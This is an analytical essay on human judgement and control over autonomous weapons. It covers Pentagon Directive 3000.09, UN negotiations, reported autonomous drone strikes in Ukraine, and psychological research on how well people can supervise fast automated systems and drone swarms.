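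Acheson also reports that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the reference to human judgement and control from the part of the draft restating existing law to the part setting out obligations specific to autonomous weapons. That makes it look more like a new requirement. A few participants wanted to go further and say that humans must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

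The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week. It had worked from a draft of 7 July and a revision of 3 September, which the UN disarmament office lists among its documents (UNODA, 2026). The July draft still contained the definition of an autonomous weapon and a set of prohibitions, as the ICRC's comments on it show. The final report kept references to control and human judgement. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. It is less certain that all five measures survived in their December form.

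Türkiye's reading is easily compatible with advance limits, since a commander who sets an area and a time limit does not exercise constant control. But Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. States could therefore agree on the report while disagreeing about whether it obliges them to do anything.

### Involvement, judgement, control or command

America's allies use similar but not identical wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes "three policy formulations" among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. The American one is the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022 for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this can mean supervising the weapon in real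 time or setting its operating limits beforehand.

"Involvement" demands less than "judgement" or "control". A technician who loads a target profile is involved in the attack that follows, even if nobody with authority has considered whether the attack is justified. "Judgement" implies that someone weighed the decision, and "control" implies that someone could affect the result. In practice the differences may be smaller, because the British policy explains its phrase with examples that would also fit the American phrase.

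NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI are more general. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, and for appropriate interaction between people and machines. Because the NATO principles cover all military AI, from logistics software to targeting, they give little guidance on which decisions in an attack a person should make.

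*Meaningful Human Command*, the 2026 paper that calls it paradoxical to buy autonomous weapons and then restrict them, proposes speaking of human command instead of human control. This fits how armed forces already work. A general tells each platoon's leader what to achieve and within what limits, and remains responsible for the order without controlling the platoon.

The comparison is weaker for a munition than for a platoon leader. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map showed a barracks can call off the attack because he understands what the general wanted. He can also refuse an unlawful order, and a court can try him if he obeys it. A munition will respond to the school only if its designers gave it a way to recognise one. A commander of such weapons has to set in advance much of what a human subordinate would decide on the spot, so tight limits matter more under "command" than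 the word suggests.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

The directive requires "appropriate" judgement but never defines the word, and critics object that such a rule permits almost anything. A commander could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement by approving an attack on a single target, or by approving attacks on all the armoured vehicles in a province for a week.

American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. Just Security describes a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings and function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. This argument is persuasive for extreme cases, where a single rule would be too strict for one weapon or too lax for another. A ship could be lost if a person had to approve every shot from its gun, but a munition that searches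 a populated valley for an hour leaves time for a person to look at each target.

The law of war also uses terms whose meaning depends on context, such as "excessive" civilian harm. But investigators and courts can examine a commander's decision afterwards and explain why the harm was excessive. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 happen inside the department that wants the weapon, and it has published little about them. Without published decisions, the meaning of "appropriate" cannot be settled case by case.

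The vagueness also makes it easier for officials to overstate what the policy guarantees. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive also sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved.

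According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the review process into law and require systems to allow human supervision. It would also require a way to stop each system. Read strictly, that would rule out munitions that nobody can contact after launch, which the directive allows officials to approve. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

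Michael Horowitz, the former official whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2023, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about another revision, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Even so, he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law, which, unlike a directive, a later defense secretary cannot rewrite.

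### The overdue revision

President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive expired on 3 September 2026. Three months later, the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The White House memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security matters, so some new rules on military AI may not be public. The memorandum calls for an annual review of the directive, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

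The memorandum does not specify what the new text should change. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident and turn a host country against American bases.

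Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field many more such systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a new four-star headquarters to begin work by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the directive.

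If the rules stay as they are, more weapons would require more senior reviews, which would add to the pressure to widen the exemptions. The Pentagon could widen them with a short amendment. If it exempted supervised attacks on equipment inside a defined area, a tank-hunting munition with a stop button would no longer need the three officials' approval.

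## The case for letting machines act without waiting for approval

Some officers, engineers and officials would let a machine attack without approval whenever waiting for a person would get people killed or lose the fight. They may keep limits on area and targets but would accept looser ones when delay is dangerous. They argue that attacks can arrive faster than people can respond, that jamming can cut the link to the operator, and that one person cannot approve attacks by hundreds of drones. Some add that a machine does not panic or take revenge.

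### How long a ship has

Defence against missiles is the clearest case, because the Earth's curvature limits the crew's time to respond. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a target is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres. This formula allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth. For a radar 25 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the distance is about 30 km. A missile at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, covers that in 100 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 33 seconds.

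The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the ship's computer needs 10 seconds to confirm that the echo is a real object, work out its course and classify it as a missile. Suppose also that the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km away, and that its interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, so it takes 5 seconds to travel that far.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
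|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | 100 s | 33 s |
| Time from the horizon to the point 5 km out | 83 s | 28 s |
| Tracking and classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a person | 68 s | 13 s |

An alert officer with 68 seconds can look at the screen, ask a question and approve the launch. Thirteen seconds may be enough for an officer who is already watching and expects an attack. If four fast missiles arrive together and the officer must approve each launch separately, the officer has about three seconds for each.

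The ship may also need time for a second shot. It would have to detect that the first interceptor had missed, which might take 3 seconds, and then launch another in time to hit the missile 5 km out. Against the slower missile, this cuts the officer's time from 68 seconds to about 58. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to launch about two seconds before the computer had finished classifying the target. Even a fully automatic ship could not do that, so it would have to fire two interceptors at the start.

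A navy can gain more time with better sensors. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives the ship more than four minutes if the missile flies at 900 m/s and the ship can use the aircraft's data. But no ship can count on having an aircraft overhead, so an automatic mode is a reasonable precaution for when there isn't one.

### Jammed links and hundreds of drones

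If a weapon cannot attack without approval, an enemy can defeat it by blocking the radio link. The enemy can also attack the operator, and drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). A drone that selects its own targets avoids both problems because it doesn't need a pilot or a radio link.

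Jamming does not always require the machine to choose a target, because onboard guidance can take a drone to one that a person picked earlier. The case for letting the machine choose is stronger when the target has moved or nobody has found it yet. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) points out that nobody can verify, even afterwards, what drones saw or attacked on jammed missions behind enemy lines. The legalistic phrase "human control before deployment" can obscure this problem.

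Having many attacks to approve at once is a staffing problem. Suppose 300 drones each find a target within the same five minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to check and approve each attack. The checks take 6,000 seconds, so the force needs 20 people who do nothing else. That is expensive but possible, particularly for armies that now assign several people to one small drone. Extra officers would not solve the problem of speed, because a ship would still have only 33 seconds.

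Some analysts also apply the speed argument to headquarters. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, based on a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow for a war in which AI agents operate in milliseconds. China also plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, which makes large central staffs vulnerable. CSIS therefore recommends smaller staffs that use AI, and says the technology already cuts decision times from days to minutes. But a person can approve an attack in minutes, so this gain supports faster planning more than firing without approval.

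In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) looks further ahead. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, could make war move faster than people can think. He expects commander's intent, the purpose that subordinates follow when their detailed orders no longer fit, to become decisive. Even then, people would still have to decide what the machines should achieve.

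### Arkin's argument about soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He compared machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. A 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq had found that about one in ten reported mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

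Arkin thought robots could eventually do better than human soldiers. They feel no fear, and no anger when a comrade dies. People under stress tend to ignore information that contradicts what they expect to see, and designers could avoid building that flaw into a machine. A robot could combine data from more sensors than a soldier can, and might report crimes by the people fighting beside it. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, even if waiting puts it at risk of being destroyed.

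To put this into practice, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack the robot was about to make against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and against whom a force may use its weapons. The governor would block any attack that violated either. Arkin did not think such a robot was ready for use, and he later supported a moratorium until machines could meet his standard.

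A robot won't attack civilians out of anger, but a commander who wants revenge can still order a massacre, and a machine is less likely than a soldier to refuse. The governor also depends on correct information. If the sensors classify a surrendering soldier as a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to him.

Arkin's point about self-protection also weakens the argument from speed. Soldiers often shoot quickly because waiting may get them killed. A robot that does not need to protect itself could wait and ask a person, if it has a communications link. So his reasoning supports making robots slow to fire at people, except when soldiers or civilians nearby are in danger.

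Other defenders compare AI with older weapons instead of with soldiers. Kramer reports that some experts think armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because an unguided bomb or shell can't detect what it will hit. This argument is convincing when an AI drone replaces a shell, but less so when it replaces a piloted drone, because that removes a person who was watching.

### The test near Bakhmut

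In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a 2024 trial. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two soldiers died. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024.

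People chose the area and the launch time, and switched the drones to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". The drones had no video feed or other link, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, so nobody could see the targets or call off an attack. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, in a remark that Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* also quotes. If that is accurate, civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers inside the area had no protection.

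The evidence is weak. All of these accounts go back to Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, and in August Small Wars Journal still treated the test as unconfirmed. The drones sent back no video, so somebody must have established the two deaths some other way. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial, and a single trial cannot show how often such drones would attack the wrong person.

He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs human approval only at the last step, Small Wars Journal reports. Although he tested an offensive weapon without human approval, he has kept it, at least for now, in a defensive one that may have very little time to act.

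### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

More is publicly known about the Russian drone that killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian experts and officials told Kramer that human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall on its way in and exploded.

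The investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals, according to *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site Meduza. That alone does not show that a drone selected its target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. A small, unencrypted Nvidia computer is better evidence. Ukrainian officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack.

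Ukraine is a party to the war, but outsiders have checked part of its account. Times reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the Times did not show the remains of the drone that killed the three people, and neither computer is known to come from that drone.

The case is weaker evidence about machine targeting than it first appears, because the three people died when the drone failed to get past a building, not because it mistook them for something else. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the wall or turned away from the people sheltering nearby. A person who only approved the target before launch would not have prevented the deaths. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test drones at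 recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as fuel pumps.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected a place. If the tanks at one petrol station count as a "specific target group", the drone might be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The drones near Bakhmut would not be, because their operators chose only an area.

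Both countries are still experimenting. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. As of August, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also cites speed as a reason for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but mostly means buying and improving weapons faster. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, and would have "service-like authorities", presumably powers over equipment and training like those of the Army or Navy. The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report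 cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

Hegseth defended the new command by saying that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons (quoted in TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command*, 2026). He wanted quantity as well as quality. He also argued that Ukraine's experience showed the value of an adaptable system rather than any one type of drone, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command would let soldiers, engineers and companies improve weapons together, and would keep more of the money and decisions close to front-line units.

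A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the autonomous warfare command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. In an October letter to the forces and industry, they said they would judge success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

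A 30 November memo that Vincent obtained makes "winning the cost exchange" part of the mission. A force loses that exchange when it fires a million-dollar missile at a drone worth a few thousand dollars. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

None of these reasons is directly about who should approve an attack. The Pentagon could buy drones more quickly and still have a person select every target. But with large numbers of cheap drones, it would be harder to find enough people to do this, and a commander with more drones than operators would have a strong incentive to let the drones select targets.

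### How far the speed argument reaches

When a missile approaches a ship, the attacker determines how long the crew has to respond, and people may die if the crew waits. The missile also has a distinctive speed and path, although crews have sometimes mistaken aircraft for missiles. The same reasoning applies to some threats on land. Soldiers who notice an attack drone 1 km away, flying towards them at 30 m/s, have 33 seconds before it reaches them, as little time as the ship has against the faster missile.

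In a planned attack on people, the attacker usually chooses when to strike. If a headquarters will still be there tomorrow, an extra half hour of checking does little harm. Even a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes leaves time for a 30-second approval. Checking can also prevent serious mistakes. TechSpot reports that American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as material for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when a human review caught the error.

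The need for speed does not explain either of the Ukrainian cases. The operators near Bakhmut picked an area and sent drones into it, and the target in the other case was a petrol station, which does not move. Removing the link to the operators gave a military advantage by protecting the drones from jamming, but it did not save anyone from an attack that was seconds away.

The hardest case is an assault at close range, such as infantry storming a trench at night. The defenders may have only seconds to react, and the targets are people who could surrender or fall wounded at any moment. An automatic gun might save the defenders. But they are present and can often decide for themselves when to fire, so the case for letting the gun fire without approval is strongest when they are asleep, outnumbered or already hit.

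Supporters can reply that planned attacks will also become contests of speed once both sides use autonomous weapons. If two drone swarms meet and one waits 20 seconds for approval, it may lose most of its drones before it fires. This is a good reason to let drones attack other drones without approval, but a much weaker reason to let them attack people, because soldiers on foot move and react more slowly than a swarm.

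## Can a person supervise a machine that acts in seconds?

The rules for automatic defences are based on the assumption that an operator can stop a wrong attack in time. If operators usually can't, Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defences in practice covers weapons that act alone.

To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice that the weapon is about to attack, realise that the target is wrong, decide to overrule the computer and press a button. Pressing the button takes about a second. Psychologists have studied the other steps since the 1940s, though mostly with simulated aircraft, control rooms and drones rather than weapons in service.

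### Watching for something that rarely happens

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic test of keeping watch in 1948. Military personnel watched a clock-like dial for two hours. Its pointer moved in single steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that, and they became slower to respond. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

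People also become slower to notice changes on screens more like those of an air defence crew. In a later experiment, 26 men and 26 women each spent two hours watching a display modelled on air traffic control. It showed 16 targets at all times, and its letters and numbers changed in a specified way ten times every half hour. The participants took significantly longer to notice these changes as the session went on.

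Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's research, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This slightly overstates Mackworth's results, since his watchers still caught about three-quarters of the signals in the second hour. But a ship's crew may stand watch for four hours at a time, and the mistake they are looking for is much rarer than Mackworth's signals.

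If the weapon sounds an alarm before it fires, the operator does not have to stare at the screen. But the alarm does not show whether the attack is a mistake, because the computer will sound the same alarm for a missile and for an aircraft that it has misidentified as one.

### When the machine is nearly always right

People may also stop checking a machine because it has been working well, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented their experiments as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the design of one such experiment.

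Twenty-four adults did three flying tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving symbol centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each one the computer did not correct. For one group, the computer corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% (14 of the 16) or 56.25% (nine of the 16). For the other group, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

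After 40 minutes, the group with changing reliability was catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. The group with constant reliability caught far fewer. It made no significant difference whether the constant level was high or low, so people became complacent even about a computer that missed nearly half the faults, if it did so at a steady rate. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

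The main qualification is that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. That suggests giving the supervisor of a weapon no other duties, such as answering the radio or tracking fuel and ammunition. But even the more reliable computer left the volunteers two faults to find every ten minutes, and no navy would accept a gun that chose the wrong target that often. A supervisor whose only job is to wait for a mistake that may come once in several years is in a position closer to that of Mackworth's subjects, but with far fewer signals to detect.

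In two later studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single failure on those displays over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. Supervisors therefore probably perform worse in service than in experiments with frequent failures.

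### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a problem also needs to understand what is going on. Researchers use "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automating decisions affects this awareness. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. Then the expert system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

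Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. The two researchers thought the loss most likely came from passively watching decisions instead of actively working them out. When the alarm sounds, an officer who has spent an hour identifying aircraft by hand probably already knows which ones took off from the local airport, but one who has only just looked up has to find that out before the weapon fires.

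The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and calculated a rank correlation for each measure. A correlation of 1 means the measure rose every time automation increased, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
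|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make recovery worse. Onnasch and colleagues compared this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. But in four of the experiments on situation awareness, more automation had no effect, and in two it improved awareness.

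The trade-off looked much sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six seem to have measured recovery. If it is right, it matters for Patriot, whose computer recommends the engagement in both of its modes. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic gives the operator the final say, but may not restore the understanding that comes from choosing the target.

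### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained much of this a decade earlier. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and used "irony" to mean an outcome opposite to what people expected. Designers automate a plant because they regard the operator as slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include emergencies.

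Taking over a plant in an emergency requires more skill than running it normally, because something has already gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't practise, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again. Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In the earlier example of a ship's time budget, the supervisor of a weapon might have 13 seconds against a fast missile.

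Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". Designers give the computer a decision because it can weigh more factors, more precisely and faster than a person can. For the same reason, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgement to overrule the computer.

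A person supervising a weapon can catch mistakes the computer makes because it lacks information. A ship's computer may calculate an aircraft's speed and course better than any officer, but the officer may know that a friendly patrol is due back at 14:20. The officer must already have that information when the alarm sounds, so briefing the crew well helps more than training them to react quickly.

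Bainbridge also thought that failures which develop within a few seconds and without warning required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Applied to air defence, this supports automatic firing at missiles, but it also counts against relying on an operator's veto as the main protection for anyone the weapon might hit by mistake. Designers would have to build that protection into the weapon, for instance by blocking it from firing into an airliner corridor.

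Remedies can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended the argument to training, procedures and design, the usual ways of improving operators' performance. For example, a navy might require supervisors to complete a 12-item checklist every ten minutes to keep them alert, but the checklist would then distract some of them at the moment the weapon fired.

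### How many vehicles one person can run

So far the operator has had only one system to watch. Engineers who want one person to run several vehicles use a simple formula for the upper limit, which they call "fan-out":

number of vehicles = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without help before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to restore it. Suppose a drone can fly safely alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can help five other drones for 10 seconds each, so one operator can handle at most six drones (50 ÷ 10 + 1).

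This assumes that the operator helps each drone the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. Vehicles wait either because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because the operator has not noticed the problem. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds and still needs only 10 seconds of the operator's time, the limit is 50 ÷ (10 + 15) + 1, or three drones instead of six.

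Six drones that each need 10 seconds of attention in every 60 would keep the operator busy all the time. According to research that Cummings and Mitchell cite, performance deteriorates significantly once operators are busy for more than 70% of the time, which here is 42 seconds in every minute. That limit allows only four drones, before counting any waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell measured real waiting times by having 12 people supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. Each used one of four screen designs with increasing amounts of computer help. In the most automated design, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put the operator on the loop.

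Including the waiting times lowered the predicted number of vehicles by 36% to 67%, depending on the screen. The 36% fall came with the 30-second veto, so delays cut the operator's capacity substantially even when the computer did most of the work. Most of the delay came from problems the operator had not noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue.

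The experiment was small, with three people per screen, and it ran several times faster than a real mission, so the times it measured do not correspond to times in battle. Many of the problems, such as a drone that kept circling because the operator had forgotten to make it fire, were also less urgent than an imminent wrong attack. A countdown to launch would be easier to notice. Still, the result is a reason not to calculate staff numbers from the simpler formula, which leaves out the largest source of delay in the experiment.

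Perkins (2025) also found the older formulas too optimistic in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*. He argued that neglect time confuses how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator actually leaves it alone. In three experiments, a model that measured the two separately predicted people's capacity better. An air force that improved a drone's autopilot might gain little if its operators still checked on the drone just as often.

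### Supervising a swarm

One person can nevertheless direct a large group if the orders are general enough. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which a single commander directed a mixed swarm of 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders chose a "play" for the swarm, as a quarterback does, and could make minor adjustments, but did not steer individual vehicles.

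The exercise is good evidence that one person can command 100 robots, but not that one person can supervise 100 separate attacks. Perkins found that when an operator commands vehicles in groups, they are measurably less able to see and direct each one. A commander might order a swarm to search a village for rocket launchers, see that the search was going well, and not notice that one drone had turned towards a tractor.

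A more recent experiment shows how awareness can fall while output rises. For *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a headset display that shows a drone fleet above a miniature three-dimensional city. Six experienced drone pilots used it to inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

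| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (10-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

When pilots went from five drones to ten, they did almost twice as much work, but their awareness of the drones fell by about a quarter. A commander who looked only at the output would have missed this decline. With 15 drones, the pilots tended to stop planning and react to alerts. One pilot said five would be comfortable in real life, ten would be "pushing it" and he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

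Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and inspecting buildings is calmer than combat. The task also let pilots safely leave most drones alone. Reacting to alerts works reasonably well when a drone can detect its own problem, such as a lost satellite signal, but badly when it has selected the wrong target with high confidence, because nothing will trigger an alert.

In battle, the number of drones can also change suddenly as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of one that vanished partway through. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more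 and improved after decreases of that size. Some participants said the large increases made them panic.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could easily report a missing drone, so their test measured only how well people keep track of many drones at once. It still suggests that a supervisor will be least reliable just after a second wave arrives. A crew would also be most likely to switch its weapons to automatic during a large attack.

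### Remedies and their measured effects

Mackworth found that shorter periods of work, breaks and feedback on performance helped keep people alert. Amphetamines also helped for a while. Shorter turns are simple but need more people. If two operators alternate every half hour through an eight-hour shift, one console needs six people a day instead of three.

Another approach, adaptive automation, passes tasks back and forth between the person and the machine as conditions change. In an experiment with 24 young adults, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes in which the computer took over one of three tasks. Automating one task helped people do the others, although the benefit faded with practice. They did not get measurably worse at a task after taking it back. They supervised the automated task less well, reporting between a quarter and a half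 of the irregularities the researchers had planted in it.

Handing control back to the operator at intervals also reduces complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this effect as well established by experiments, although psychologists lacked a strong theory to explain it. For example, an air defence crew could identify aircraft by hand for part of each watch while keeping the automatic mode available for missiles.

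Designers can instead give the person a permanent share of the decisions. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. This probably helps, but Onnasch and colleagues found no level that gave the benefits of automation without some loss when the automation failed. The person's share also has to be worth the effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made the overall results worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

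Evidence on better displays is mixed. Cummings and Mitchell tested one screen that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help, and they did worse than people with a plainer timeline. Onnasch and colleagues found no benefit from clearer displays across their 18 experiments, but they had too little data to rule one out.

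Training with planted failures is the most promising option for military crews, who already use simulators. Bahner, Huper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had experienced failures during training checked an automated aid more thoroughly afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so well-trained crews might recover better than the participants did on average. Bainbridge thought simulators should teach general strategies for solving problems, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

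She also warned against artificially raising the failure rate of the working system to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. With a live weapon, a crew that has seen 20 false targets planted by its trainers may also dismiss a real missile as another false one.

### From student volunteers to trained crews

Fourteen of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used students as participants. An air defence crew has months of training, works as a team and knows that lives depend on the result, but it also stands longer watches, sees failures much less often and has far more reason to be afraid. The trade-off between routine work and recovery looked no different in the experiments that used experts, but there were only three of them.

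More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that cannot be predicted from their parts. They would rather study such workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find. If they are right, experiments on students do not show whether a Patriot crew will fail or whether a new display will help it.

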